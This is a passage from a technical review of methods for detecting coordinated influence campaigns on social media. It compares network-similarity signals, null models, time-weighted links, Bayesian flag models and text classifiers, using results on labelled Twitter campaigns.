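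Popular items also make the network enormous. One URL shared by 500 accounts connects 124,750 pairs. In *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior*, Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the tweets that Nizzoli and colleagues had collected before the 2019 British election, and linked accounts that had mentioned the same users. Before filtering, 61,177 accounts had 1.15 billion links, about 61% of all possible pairs. They dropped pairs with fewer than 48 mentions in common, then the weaker half of the remaining links, which left 15,904 accounts and 1.3 million links. Nearly all the raw links came from ordinary overlap in a national conversation, even though they had already excluded mentions of the parties and leaders whose names were used to collect the tweets.

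### How single signals fare on known campaigns

Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, ran a range of published methods on the 26 labelled Twitter campaigns from Seckin and colleagues. Some of these methods flag every account that has at least one link in the filtered network, so their precision and recall are easy to compare. Here they are for the campaigns from the United Arab Emirates and Ecuador:

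| Rule for linking two accounts | UAE: precision | UAE: recall | Ecuador: precision | Ecuador: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sequence of hashtags on one day, for accounts using at least five | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| One reposted the other within 10 seconds, at least twice | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| One reposted the other within 60 seconds, at least twice | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
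| Near-identical text, at most ten posts apart in the data | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.83 |

Matching near-identical text found most accounts in both campaigns, but in Ecuador 87% of the accounts it flagged were controls. Reposts within 10 seconds almost always came from campaign accounts, but identified very few of those accounts. In the Cuban data, by contrast, widening the limit from 10 to 60 seconds raised recall from 0.12 to 0.59 and lowered precision only from 0.87 to 0.75. The 60-second limit worked much better for Cuba than for the UAE, and nobody could have known this in advance.

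Campaign accounts make up 26% of the UAE data and under 4% of Ecuador's, so the same rule will have higher precision on the UAE data. On near-identical text, Ecuador's precision of 0.13 is a larger proportional improvement over flagging at random than the UAE's 0.58. Campaign accounts also have far longer timelines than controls in this dataset, which gives them more chances to match another account, so recall is probably overstated for every rule in the table.

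Iannucci and colleagues compared 20 methods. Counting the reposts that two accounts had in common, a very popular approach, had the worst average rank and failed on the Iranian campaigns. Hashtags and mentions worked better on those campaigns, and on the Armenian and Russian ones, which relied on text. Links were often a weak signal too. When Iannucci and colleagues grouped accounts that had shared the same link within five minutes, the groups gave almost no indication, on some campaigns, of which accounts belonged to the operation.

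Unlike the other signals, the posting app shows how an account was run, regardless of what it posted. Pote and colleagues applied the standard procedure to the apps used by accounts in 43 operations and kept only pairs with a similarity of 1, meaning identical patterns of app use. This left 1,747 accounts in 91 groups. The largest group, 260 accounts from the Ecuadorian campaign, had posted through a social media management tool called MoreSocial.net. Of the 33,670 possible pairs in that group, 5,810 had daily activity with a correlation above 0.8.

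The same network also shows how the signal fails. The 81 accounts in one group shared only Twitter's app for Google TV and came from campaigns attributed to China, Egypt and Turkey. Another group contained users of Twitter for Mac from campaigns attributed to four countries. TF-IDF gives these apps high weights because they are uncommon, but there is no reason to think the accounts in either group had one operator.

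### Letting a match fade with time

Two accounts that share the same link a minute apart are more suspicious than two that share it a month apart. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021), by Weber and Neumann, gives the usual reasoning, which is that many people share the same link, but few do so repeatedly within a short time of each other unless they are coordinating. Most methods therefore set a fixed time window and count a match only if both actions fall inside it. In the studies that Mannocci and colleagues surveyed, windows range from one second to more than a week.

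If time windows run back to back, hour by hour, two shares of the same link at 11:59 and 12:01 fall into different windows and do not count as a match. Overlapping windows, or windows that open whenever an account acts, catch such pairs but take more computing. Any window of fixed length still treats a gap just inside its limit as full evidence and a gap just outside it as none.

Iannucci and colleagues replaced the window with a gradual decline. For one signal, the link between accounts *u* and *v* has the weight

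$$w_{uv} = \sum_k \sum_{\Delta t} \frac{e^{-\beta\,\Delta t}}{n_k - 1}$$

Here *k* runs over the items both accounts used, and *n* is the number of accounts that used the item. The time gaps Δt run from each use by one account to the next use by the other. The parameter β sets how fast a match loses value.

Suppose one account uses a hashtag at 5:55, 6:00 and 6:15, and another uses it at 6:02. The first account's uses fall 7 minutes before, 2 minutes before and 13 minutes after the second's. With β at 0.1 per minute, these gaps contribute 0.50, 0.82 and 0.27, or 1.59 in total. If four accounts in total used the hashtag, the weight is 1.59/3 = 0.53. If 500 did, it is 1.59/499, or about 0.003. Raising β to 1 per minute leaves almost nothing except the two-minute gap's contribution, and setting it to 0 makes all gaps count equally.

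Each signal gets its own β, because a repost usually follows within minutes while a hashtag can stay in use for days. To choose β without labelled accounts, Iannucci and colleagues tried values from 0 to 10 and kept the one that gave the highest modularity. Modularity measures how sharply a network divides into groups by comparing the density of links inside the groups with the density expected in a random network. They acknowledge that this procedure always produces groups, whether or not any accounts are coordinating.

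Pote and colleagues object that the model assumes coordination happens in short bursts, although members of one campaign may act at quite different times. This is only partly right, since a low β lets matches far apart in time count. A more serious worry is that the formula adds up matches without dividing by how active the accounts are. Where campaign accounts have the longest timelines, this could strengthen the links between them for reasons unrelated to coordination.

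### Combining signals

Campaigns leave different signals, so it helps to use several at once. The simplest way is a union of networks, in which two accounts are linked if any signal links them. Unions quickly become dense. When Pote and colleagues linked every pair of accounts with any similarity, each campaign's network contained at least 60% of all possible links, and an account's position in the network was a poor indicator of whether it was coordinated. An operator could also have accounts like or follow people at random to hide the real connections among meaningless ones.

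Requiring accounts to be connected on every signal leaves very few of them. Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues compared networks built from five signals (reposts, replies, links, mentions and hashtags) on the British election tweets and on the largest Russian campaign with its controls. In the British data, 39,646 accounts had a connection in at least one network, but only 257 had a connection that appeared in all five. In the Russian data, the corresponding figures were 6,921 and 6.

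Between these extremes, researchers can keep the signals as separate layers of a multiplex network and search for groups that are connected across some of the layers. This makes sense if the layers contain different information, as some did in the British data. Reposts and replies had no large group in common, although reposts and mentions produced the same large groups. Mannocci and colleagues then checked which of the groups found in single layers were still found after each way of combining the layers. With Louvain, a widely used group-finding algorithm, the union lost more groups than the multiplex network did. With another algorithm, Infomap, the British result was reversed, because the multiplex version merged nearly all accounts into a few huge groups. The choice of algorithm can therefore matter as much as how the signals are combined.

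Surviving groups are not necessarily campaigns, and only the Russian data had labels to check them against. In that data, the largest groups each consisted almost entirely of either campaign accounts or controls. When Infomap grouped accounts using reposts alone, the largest group had 772 accounts, 99% of them from the campaign, and the next two had 292 and 205, all controls. Similarity separated campaign accounts from controls very well, but it formed tight groups of both, so an analyst without labels would not know which group to investigate.

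Iannucci and colleagues also kept their signals in layers, using time-weighted reposts, hashtags, mentions and links. They ranked 20 methods on each of the 26 campaigns by weighted precision, roughly the share of campaign accounts in a typical campaign account's group. Their four-layer model had the best average rank, 3.12. A much simpler method, which linked accounts that had mentioned the same user within five minutes, was second at 3.38. When the methods were ranked on all six measures, the simple method came first and the four-layer model second.

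Weighted precision also leaves out accounts that a method doesn't group with any others, so a method can score 1.00 after grouping only a handful of the campaign's members. On the UAE campaign, the four-layer model's best group contained only campaign accounts, but just 3% of them (about 110 of 3,658). Twitter's labels are not enough to determine whether the model missed the rest of the operation or accurately identified one team within it.

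The layered model does offer some protection against choosing the wrong signal. An analyst looking for a new campaign does not know whether its accounts will push hashtags or repost one another, and a method that uses only links would have been useless on many of these 26 campaigns.

Pote and colleagues combined signals by vote, starting with five: hashtags, links, reposted posts, reposted users and posting times. For each signal, they kept only the pairs of accounts whose similarity was too high to plausibly be due to chance. They then counted how many signals still linked each pair. An account's score is the highest count for any pair it belongs to. Adding the app used for posting raised the median AUC from 0.56 to 0.64, with gains on every campaign except Cuba's. In a paired statistical test, the probability of such a consistent gain arising by chance was below 1 in 10,000.

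The improvement is real, but the baseline was little better than chance. Even with all six signals, campaign accounts scored significantly higher than controls in only 16 of the 26 campaigns. This may be partly because the score can only be a whole number from 0 to 6, so many accounts tie. The improvement is still evidence that the app field, which X has since removed, held information the other signals lacked.

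### Other platforms

Almost all of this work uses Twitter, where reposts, hashtags and timestamps are easy to collect. On other platforms, researchers have to find equivalents, and the nodes of the network also change. On Facebook, outside researchers have mostly seen public pages and groups, and on Telegram they see channels, which broadcast to subscribers. One person may run several channels or share one with others.

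On TikTok, accounts can be compared by how they reuse one another's videos. A duet plays a user's video beside someone else's, and a stitch opens with a clip from another video. The survey by Mannocci and colleagues lists one study that linked accounts whose duets and stitches used the same source video, and also compared their text, hashtags, replies, links and posting times. Another study compared music and audio tracks. Popular sounds spread quickly on TikTok without coordination, so giving more weight to rare items probably matters more there than on Twitter. The 26 labelled campaigns are from Twitter, so they cannot be used to test how well these signals work.

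Comparing accounts across platforms narrows the choice further. A repost refers to a post that exists on one platform only, and writing style differs between a Telegram channel and a post on X. Links are the same everywhere, once a program has expanded the shortened ones. Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, therefore used links to connect accounts across platforms and compared text only within each platform. They collected posts about the US presidential election from May and June 2024:

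| Platform | Accounts, pages or channels | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 6,137 | 46,310 |
| X | 178,379 | 6,021,428 |
| Telegram | 15,537 | 4,309,880 |

To compare links, they kept accounts that had shared at least ten different links, discarded very rare and very common links, and applied the TF-IDF and cosine procedure. To compare text, they used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that paraphrases could match. They compared only posts made within a day of each other and kept pairs with an average similarity of at least 0.95. Finally, they selected the best-connected accounts in the network.

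The link network joined accounts on X and Telegram into one large group, while the Facebook accounts stayed mostly separate. That separation may only reflect how little Facebook data the study had, since Facebook supplied under 1% of the posts. On Telegram, the coordinated channels were about 1% of those in the data but shared more than 2,000 messages linking to Russian state-affiliated media, nearly half of all messages that did so.

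Links and text identified almost entirely different accounts. In total, Cinus and colleagues flagged 233 channels on Telegram, 764 accounts on X and 25 on Facebook, and the overlap between the two methods was 1.3%, 0.5% and zero respectively. They argued that this supports using both signals, since different networks may push different agendas in different ways. But two unreliable detectors would also produce low overlap, and without labelled accounts the researchers could not rule this out.

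One of its findings suggests caution about the word "inauthentic" in the title. All 16 Facebook accounts that the text comparison flagged had ties to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American media network. Outlets in the same network have an ordinary reason to publish the same text, and Cinus and colleagues found almost nothing misleading or inflammatory in these accounts' posts.

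## Telling coordination from coincidence

Two accounts that post a lot will look alike even if their owners have no connection. Silva and colleagues measured this effect on the hashtags in the Cuban data from Seckin and colleagues. They randomly assigned hashtags to pairs of equally active accounts and computed each pair's similarity with the TF-IDF and cosine procedure. The median similarity was about 0.2 when each account had ten hashtag uses and above 0.9 when each had 500.

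Busy accounts can look coordinated by chance. As a simplified example, suppose every account picks at random from the same 40 equally popular hashtags. Two accounts with *k* uses each then have a similarity of roughly *k*/(*k* + 39), which is 0.20 for 10 uses, 0.72 for 100 and 0.93 for 500. Accounts with ten uses have mostly used different hashtags, while accounts with 500 uses have each used all 40 about equally often. A rule that links accounts with a similarity above 0.7 would link nearly all the busy accounts, although none of them are coordinating.

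### Cut-offs and time windows

The usual safeguard is a strict cut-off, which keeps only the links that seem too strong to be coincidence. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, tested this on Twitter campaigns from China, Cuba, Egypt and the UAE, Iran, Russia and Venezuela, using control accounts that had posted with the same hashtags. They applied the cut-offs from earlier studies, then searched for the ones that gave the highest AUC:

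| Signal | Usual cut-off | AUC | Best cut-off | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reposts | Strongest 0.5% of links | 0.55 | Strongest 20% | 0.69 |
| Same links | Strongest 0.5% of links | 0.61 | Strongest 20% | 0.72 |
| Same sequence of hashtags | At least five hashtags | 0.59 | At least three hashtags, strongest 35% | 0.68 |
| Fast reposts of the same users | Within 10 seconds | 0.53 | Within 60 seconds, strongest half | 0.62 |
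| Similar text | Similarity of at least 0.7 | 0.47 | Similarity of at least 0.95 | 0.52 |

The usual cut-offs were little better than guessing, and they were too strict for every signal except text. Earlier researchers had no labelled accounts and chose cautious values to avoid accusing genuine users, so their cut-offs missed most of the campaign. Luceri and colleagues needed labelled accounts to find better cut-offs, and nobody has labels for a new campaign. Even with the better cut-offs, no signal scored above 0.72.

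A comparison of 20 methods by Iannucci and colleagues also provides evidence against strict cut-offs. Three of the methods linked accounts that had used the same mention, hashtag or URL within five minutes of each other. The researchers ran each one with and without a filter that kept only links at least one standard deviation stronger than average. The filter worsened the methods' average rank on weighted precision, where 1 is best, from 3.4 to 5.3 for mentions, from 5.6 to 8.9 for hashtags and from 10.0 to 13.0 for URLs. On the UAE campaign, the best group that the hashtag method found shrank from 14% of the campaign's accounts to 2%. Precision was 1.00 both times, so the filter removed campaign accounts without improving precision.

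A time window is also a cut-off, on timing instead of strength. Suppose 500 accounts share a link at random moments during one day. Any two of them have about a 0.7% chance of posting within five minutes of each other, so about 865 of the 124,750 pairs will match by coincidence. If the same accounts also share a second link at random moments, only about six pairs will match on both. This is why many methods require repeated matches. Real crowds don't post at random moments, though. After a goal or an explosion, thousands of people post within minutes, and the same football fans do so every week, so they can match repeatedly without coordinating.

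Iannucci and colleagues first tested their time-weighted method on simulated data, in which six coordinated accounts acted in bursts and 40 genuine ones acted at random times over a week. The method never put the two kinds of account in the same group. It did much worse on real campaigns with very few accounts, with a weighted precision of 0.52 on Qatar's and 0.42 on two of Russia's. Among the rules for fast reposts, shorter windows ranked lower, with the 60-second rule 12th of the 20 methods, the 30-second rule 14th and the 10-second rule 19th. A neural network that models how accounts influence one another's activity ranked 15th, far behind the simpler method of matching mentions within five minutes.

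### Coordination as a matter of degree

A single cut-off also affects some groups much more than others. Nizzoli and colleagues applied a similarity cut-off of 0.9, which Pacheco and colleagues had proposed for similar data, to their network of British election accounts, and six links remained. When they lowered the cut-off to 0.7 and then 0.5, the Conservative group grew much more than the Labour group or the pension campaigners.

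Instead of a cut-off, they used a filter that compares each link with the same account's other links. If an account has *k* links, and one of them has a share *s* of their total weight, then the probability of so large a share arising at random is

$$(1 - s)^{k-1}$$

Two accounts might each have ten links, one of them with a weight of 0.8. If the first account's link weights add up to 2, this link has a share of 0.4 and the probability is 0.6⁹, or about 0.01. If the second account's link weights add up to 8, the share is 0.1 and the probability is 0.39. The filter therefore keeps the first account's link but drops the second's unless that link stands out for the account at the other end.

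Nizzoli and colleagues then removed the weakest links in steps. After each step they searched for groups again, starting from the groups they had just found. The point at which a group breaks up indicates how coordinated it is. On a scale where 0.9 means only the strongest tenth of the links remain, the loan charge campaigners scored about 0.9 and a group that attacked Labour over antisemitism scored about 0.55. Supporters of the main parties dropped out gradually along the whole scale.

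This describes a political conversation far better than a list of suspects does. It also led Nizzoli and colleagues to conclude that every online community is coordinated to some extent, which gives an analyst no threshold for deciding when coordination is suspicious. The filter also ignores how similar two busy accounts would be by chance, because it only compares a link with its neighbours.

### Ranking accounts by centrality

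Luceri and colleagues argued that it matters more how many accounts an account resembles than how closely it resembles any one of them. A campaign account should resemble many of its colleagues. They linked two accounts if any of five signals linked them, and then ranked the accounts by eigenvector centrality, which is high for accounts with links to other highly central accounts. The centrality *x* of account *u* is

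$$x_u = \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_v a_{uv}\, x_v$$

where *a* is 1 if *u* and *v* have a link and 0 otherwise, and λ is a constant for the whole network.

With both methods tuned on the labels, ranking accounts by centrality had a precision 0.42 higher on average than removing weak connections, and similar recall. On the combined network, the average AUC was 0.83 and the average F1 0.76. Combining the signals helped because no single signal covered every account. The network of shared reposts contained 94% of the Cuban campaign's accounts and 58% of the Chinese campaign's, while the network of shared links contained 44% of the Cuban accounts and 77% of the Chinese ones. The combined network contained at least 84% of the accounts from each country.

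The same ranking worked poorly for Pote and colleagues on the 26 campaigns, where their combined networks contained at least 60% of all possible links. To see why this density matters, suppose a network of 1,000 accounts contains 50 campaign accounts that are all linked to one another, and all other links are random. If 1% of the other possible links exist, a campaign account has about 59 links and a control about 10. If 60% exist, the numbers are about 619 and 599. Ordinary differences in how active people are can easily hide a 3% gap.

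The two teams' choice of signals probably explains much of the disagreement. Pote and colleagues included posting times, and almost any two busy accounts will post in the same half-hour at some point. Luceri and colleagues dropped that signal as ineffective, and they counted hashtags only if accounts used them in the same order.

Luceri and colleagues' result may also be too optimistic, because the campaign accounts have longer timelines, which give them more chances to acquire links and so raise their centrality. They acknowledge that the controls might be separate in the network for reasons other than being genuine.

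One recommendation for analysts without labels is to flag accounts with a centrality above 0.01, which gave a precision above 99% on the campaigns tested. This threshold may not suit networks of other sizes, because centralities are usually scaled so that their squares add up to 1. If all accounts were equally central, each would score about 0.03 in a network of 1,000 accounts and about 0.003 in a network of 100,000, so the rule would flag everyone in the smaller network and nobody in the larger one.

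### Calculating what chance would produce

A null model addresses the problem of busy accounts directly, by calculating how similar two accounts would be if each had chosen its items at random. The version that Silva and colleagues published in October 2026 uses reposts, hashtags and links. For each signal, they:

1. List every use of an item as a row with two columns, the account and the item. An account that used one hashtag three times gets three rows.
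2. Compute the actual similarity of each pair of accounts.
3. Shuffle the item column and leave the account column alone. Each account is still as active as before and each item as popular, but who used what is now random.
4. Draw 100,000 chance similarities for each combination of activity levels, such as an account with 20 uses and one with 300.
5. Count how many of these are at least as high as the actual similarity, and compute a p-value.

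If *b* of the *B* = 100,000 chance similarities reach the actual one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}$$

For example, if 600 do, *p* is 601/100,001, or about 0.006. Adding 1 to both numbers prevents a *p* of exactly zero, so the lowest possible value is about 0.00001. Pairs with no items in common get a *p* of 1. Repeating step 3 in full would take too much computing, so Silva and colleagues instead draw items at random from the list, which preserves each item's popularity on average.

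Two pairs of accounts from the Cuban hashtag data illustrate the result. Both have a similarity of about 0.74. The less active pair has a *p* below 0.01, so accounts with so little activity would rarely be this similar by chance. The more active pair has a *p* above 0.9, so most pairs of equally active accounts would be more similar by chance. Any cut-off on similarity would treat the two pairs the same.

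A single low p-value still proves little, because there are so many pairs. In a sample of about 800,000 linked pairs from the same data, fewer than 1% had a *p* below 0.01, which is no more than chance would produce. Pote and colleagues also use a null model, based on 1,000 shuffles, and apply a correction that limits the proportion of false links among those they keep. Silva and colleagues apply no correction and use the p-values only to rank accounts, combining them to make the ranking more reliable.

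The method combines the signals by multiplying their *p*-values. Suppose two accounts have a *p* of 0.10 for reposts and 0.05 for hashtags, and share no links, which gives a *p* of 1 for links. Their combined value is 0.10 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.005, which is lower than either signal gives alone. An account's score is the product of its combined values with every account that shares at least one item with it. A lower score means a more suspicious account.

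Multiplying across partners makes the score depend heavily on the number of partners. An account with 200 partners and an unremarkable value of 0.5 with each would score 0.5²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁶⁰. An account with one partner and the lowest possible *p* on all three signals would score about 10⁻¹⁵ and rank as less suspicious. Busy accounts tend to have more partners, so multiplying can bring back some of the effect of activity that the null model removed.

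Silva and colleagues tested eight variants on the nine campaigns with enough active accounts. The table compares three of them, all of which multiply across signals. One multiplies across all partners, another uses only the most suspicious partner, and the third removes links with a combined value above 0.05 and ranks accounts by eigenvector centrality.

| Campaign | Campaign accounts | Controls | AUC, all partners | AUC, strongest partner | AUC, centrality |
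|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 475 | 104 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Cuba | 428 | 1,505 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Ecuador | 227 | 358 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| UAE | 2,822 | 450 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Iran 3 | 173 | 113 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| China 1 | 124 | 1,106 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Iran 4 | 227 | 283 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Iran 1 | 313 | 416 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Iran 6 | 148 | 700 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
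| Mean | | | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

An AUC below 0.5 means the ranking tends to be backwards. On Iran 6, a random campaign account ranked as more suspicious than a random control only 34% of the time. Reversing the ranking would raise the AUC to 0.66, but without labels nobody would know to reverse it. Another variant, which counts each account's significant links, had an AUC of 0.33 on Iran 6 because the genuine accounts there usually had more significant links than the campaign's.

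The mean of 0.75 therefore covers three near-perfect or very good results, several mediocre ones and one that would mislead an analyst. Pote and colleagues obtained a lower median of 0.64, but the figures are not comparable because they tested 26 campaigns, including very small ones. Silva and colleagues do not compare their method with other detectors, and conclude that no variant is clearly the best.

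The null model also has a weakness on the largest campaigns, because it measures an item's popularity in data that include the campaign itself. In the Cuban data, campaign accounts wrote more than three-quarters of the posts, so the hashtags they used most look popular and sharing them looks less suspicious. The method still reached 0.97 on Cuba, but it could miss a campaign that dominates a small conversation.

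### Combining topics with weak signs of inauthenticity

Null models measure only whether accounts behave alike. Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024), in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, add information about the accounts themselves. They look for groups whose members push the same narratives and also share characteristics that are slightly suspicious. Hashtags stand in for narratives, and there are five characteristics, which they call flags:

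- an unverified profile with no description
- an unverified profile with fewer than 100 tweets
- text that several accounts have posted more than ten times in total
- posting through an unusual app
- an average of more than 100 tweets a day

Each flag is weak evidence on its own. The method first selects the 40 hashtags whose users have a flag unusually often, allowing for sample size, since 100 flagged accounts out of 200 is stronger evidence than one out of two. A Bayesian model then sorts the accounts into one large group and three small ones. The large group is presumed genuine and has average rates of flags and hashtags, while the small groups may have much higher rates. The model learns these rates from unlabelled data and gives each account a probability of belonging to a small group.

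Tweets about Xinjiang, a region of China, illustrate the effect of combining evidence. About three in 1,000 accounts in the data belonged to Chinese campaigns. In the larger campaign, 98% of accounts had an unverified profile with no description, compared with 21% of ordinary accounts, and 93% used #xinjiang, compared with 12%. If these traits are independent within each group, the two together are (0.98 × 0.93)/(0.21 × 0.12), or about 36, times as common in the campaign as outside it. That raises the probability that an account with both belongs to the campaign from 0.3% to about 10%. Replacing #xinjiang with #unhumanrightscouncil raises the probability to about 97%, because only 0.003% of other accounts used that hashtag. However, only 6% of campaign accounts used it, so this combination misses most of the campaign. The model therefore needs many flags and hashtags to find most of a campaign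 without misidentifying many other accounts.

Smith and colleagues tested the method on four topics, at base rates far lower than those in the data from Seckin and colleagues. The scores in this table are average precision:

| | Xinjiang | Hong Kong | US election debates | Black Lives Matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign accounts | about 1,300 | about 2,100 | 59 | 121 |
| All other accounts | 450,000 | 970,000 | 110,000 | 69,800 |
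| Random ranking | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| Flags only | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Hashtags only | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Flags and hashtags | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| The same model, trained with labels | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

On every topic, combining the two kinds of evidence worked better than using either alone. When Smith and colleagues used the most popular hashtags instead of the suspicious ones, average precision on Xinjiang fell to 0.015. The journal version, *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2025), adds that the method did much better than two existing unsupervised detectors on all four topics.

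The results were good for the two topics with large Chinese campaigns and much weaker for the smaller Iranian and Russian campaigns. The model gave different answers from run to run, so the results were averaged over 20 or 40 runs per topic. For the election debates, ordinary tweets were collected only if they contained "with" and "had" as well as a candidate's name, but campaign tweets did not have to meet this requirement. This difference could have raised or lowered the score.

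### Fans, activists and the analyst's decision

Fans and activists do act alike, so a method that rules out coincidence will still flag them. Silva and colleagues assume in their null model that every account picks from the same pool of items. Two supporters of the same football club pick from a much smaller pool, so they will get a low p-value even if they have never been in contact. They name this as a limitation, since their model doesn't account for topics or communities. It may also explain the Iran 6 result, where the controls could have had more interests in common than the Iranian operators did.

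Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem at realistic base rates. If a detector found every campaign account in the Xinjiang data but also flagged 1% of the others, it would flag about 4,500 ordinary accounts and 1,300 campaign accounts, a precision of 0.22. Smith and colleagues designed their flags to steer the model away from genuine groups, but a fifth of ordinary accounts in that data also had a bare profile, so someone who has just joined to support a cause looks like a new fake persona.

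Other indicators can also mislead. Nizzoli and colleagues found that the loan charge campaigners had higher automation scores than any other group. Twitter suspensions were more informative for the pension campaigners. Their most coordinated members had been suspended less often than the rest, which the researchers took as a possible sign of an authentic grassroots campaign. But a suspension is the platform's own judgement and usually comes too late to help with detection.

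Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, look for distorted ratings before they look at accounts. For each product and period, they measure how far the ratings depart from the usual pattern and subtract the departure expected by chance. They then add up these results for each account that took part. A manipulator's results accumulate, whereas an ordinary busy reviewer's positive and negative results tend to cancel out. To test the method, they planted fake manipulation in real Amazon reviews and compared each manipulating account with a copy that had reviewed the same products at the same times without manipulating them. Counting reviews could not tell the two apart, while their method had an AUC of 0.74. Ratings suit this approach because they have a usual pattern to depart from, which a political argument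 may not. Enthusiastic fans can also shift a rating, and Guo and colleagues stress that a distorted result does not establish coordination or intent.

People therefore have to decide whether a coordinated group is authentic. Iannucci and colleagues write that a human analyst must separate malicious coordination from grassroots activity in the groups they detect. They assume that the analyst will read a sample of a group's accounts and, after repeatedly finding evidence of an operation, flag the whole group. If 80 of a group's 100 accounts belonged to a campaign, this would wrongly flag 20 genuine users. Vargas and colleagues likewise intended their classifier's output as evidence for analysts to investigate further.

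Pote and colleagues investigated the ten largest groups in each of their networks by reading the groups' most common hashtags, measuring how much they reposted and how closely their daily activity matched, and comparing the findings with earlier reports. The group of Ecuadorian accounts that posted through MoreSocial.net mixed attacks on a mayor with football and shopping offers. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, had already linked MoreSocial.net to pro-government messages. Two groups from the Internet Research Agency spread the same invented stories, including one about a disaster at a chemical plant, but had no accounts in common. Pote and colleagues suggest that the operators separated the groups to reduce the risk of detection.

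Pote and colleagues knew from the start that all these accounts belonged to campaigns, because the accounts came from Twitter's archive. Even so, they could not identify any manipulation tactic in one group of 39 Internet Research Agency accounts, which posted through eight apps with names like "mr. Anderson", mostly about sport, music, news and health.

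## Training a classifier on known campaigns

A supervised detector learns from labelled examples which accounts belong to an operation, whereas an unsupervised detector finds accounts that behave alike and an analyst decides which of them belong to one. To build a supervised detector, researchers describe each account as a list of numbers, train a classifier on some labelled campaign and control accounts, and test it on accounts they held back.

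Most researchers hold back test accounts at random, so these accounts come from the same campaign as the training accounts or from other campaigns by the same actor. This within-campaign test measures how well a classifier finds the rest of a partly exposed campaign. Platforms need to do this, for example when they have traced 60 of an operator's 100 accounts and want to find the other 40. But a high score does not mean that the classifier would recognise a new campaign.

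Detectors differ mainly in the evidence they use, which determines what a researcher has to collect:

| Input to the classifier | What it requires besides labels | Least evidence it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Text of an account's posts | A language model that covers the campaign's languages | One post |
| Order and timing of actions | Complete histories with timestamps | A few actions |
| Change in behaviour between sessions | Histories that span several sessions | Three sessions |
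| Choices after each event, such as a reply | The account's actions and other people's replies to it | About three actions |
| Position in a similarity network | Histories of all the other accounts too | One item shared with another account |

### The text of posts

In 2020, Alizadeh and colleagues published an early example, *Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations*. Their classifier used only human-interpretable features of a post's content, so it needed no follower lists or platform records. They tested it on Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan campaigns aimed at Americans on Twitter, and on Russian activity on Reddit. The classifier's macro-F1 ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 across campaigns and platforms, and was 0.82 on Reddit, according to a comparison of earlier work in *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026). The highest scores may be partly due to the randomly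 chosen controls.

*Research & Policy Briefs July 21, 2020* (2020), a bulletin from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs, reports two warnings from researchers. The classifier needs examples of recent campaign activity that someone has already identified. The combination of features that indicates a campaign also changes over time and from one campaign to another, so the labels go out of date.

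Newer classifiers replace hand-picked features with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent each post's meaning. The researcher averages the embeddings for each account. A multilingual model can compare accounts that write in different languages. But averaging hides some evidence. If an operator's account has 90 posts about football and ten about a protest movement, its average will be close to a football fan's.

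Text classifiers can also be less accurate when an account has little activity. On the Russian Reddit accounts that Schneider and colleagues studied, a classifier using text embeddings had a macro-F1 of 0.74 after an account's first three actions, 0.90 after 50 and 0.91 with the full history.

Large language models can also classify accounts without labelled examples. Liu and colleagues gave a model an account's timeline with a description of two roles, "IO account" and "Control account", and asked which one fitted. To rank accounts, they measured how close the answer was in meaning to each label and converted the result into a probability. However, the prompt describes the controls as accounts that used the campaign's hashtags during the same period, which is how the dataset's controls were chosen. It also describes their timelines as more varied than those of campaign accounts, and an analyst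 looking for a new campaign would not know whether that was true. A language model may also have seen some of the campaigns' posts during training, because Twitter's archive has been public since 2018.

Other researchers look for copied text. *Duplicating Deceit* (Shafin and Carbunar, 2025) analysed more than 12 million posts from 5,493 accounts that had posted identical copies of stories AltNews, an Indian fact-checking organisation, had verified as false. Fewer than 1% of the accounts behaved like bots, so a bot detector would have missed nearly all of them. A follow-up, *IO-X* (Shafin, Siddique and Carbunar, 2026), aims to detect influence operations on X that duplicate content and to attribute them to whoever is responsible. Duplication is a narrow signal, though, and it may become narrower, because a language model can easily reword a script for every account.

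A classifier that uses links has a related problem, because it can simply memorise the campaign's own websites. Gabriel, Broniatowski and Johnson (2023) dealt with this in *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning*. For each web domain *i*, they computed how much more common it was among the campaign's links than among those of a baseline group:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\text{domain } i\text{'s share of the campaign's links}}{\text{domain } i\text{'s share of the baseline's links}}$$

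They then removed every domain whose ratio exceeded a chosen maximum. Suppose a domain accounts for 200 of a campaign's 10,000 links and 100 of the baseline's 100,000. Its shares are 2% and 0.1%, so γ is 20, and a maximum of 10 would remove it. The classifier then relies on domains that ordinary people also share. This removes the strongest evidence about the known campaign, but the remaining evidence is more likely to apply to another one.

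### The order and timing of actions

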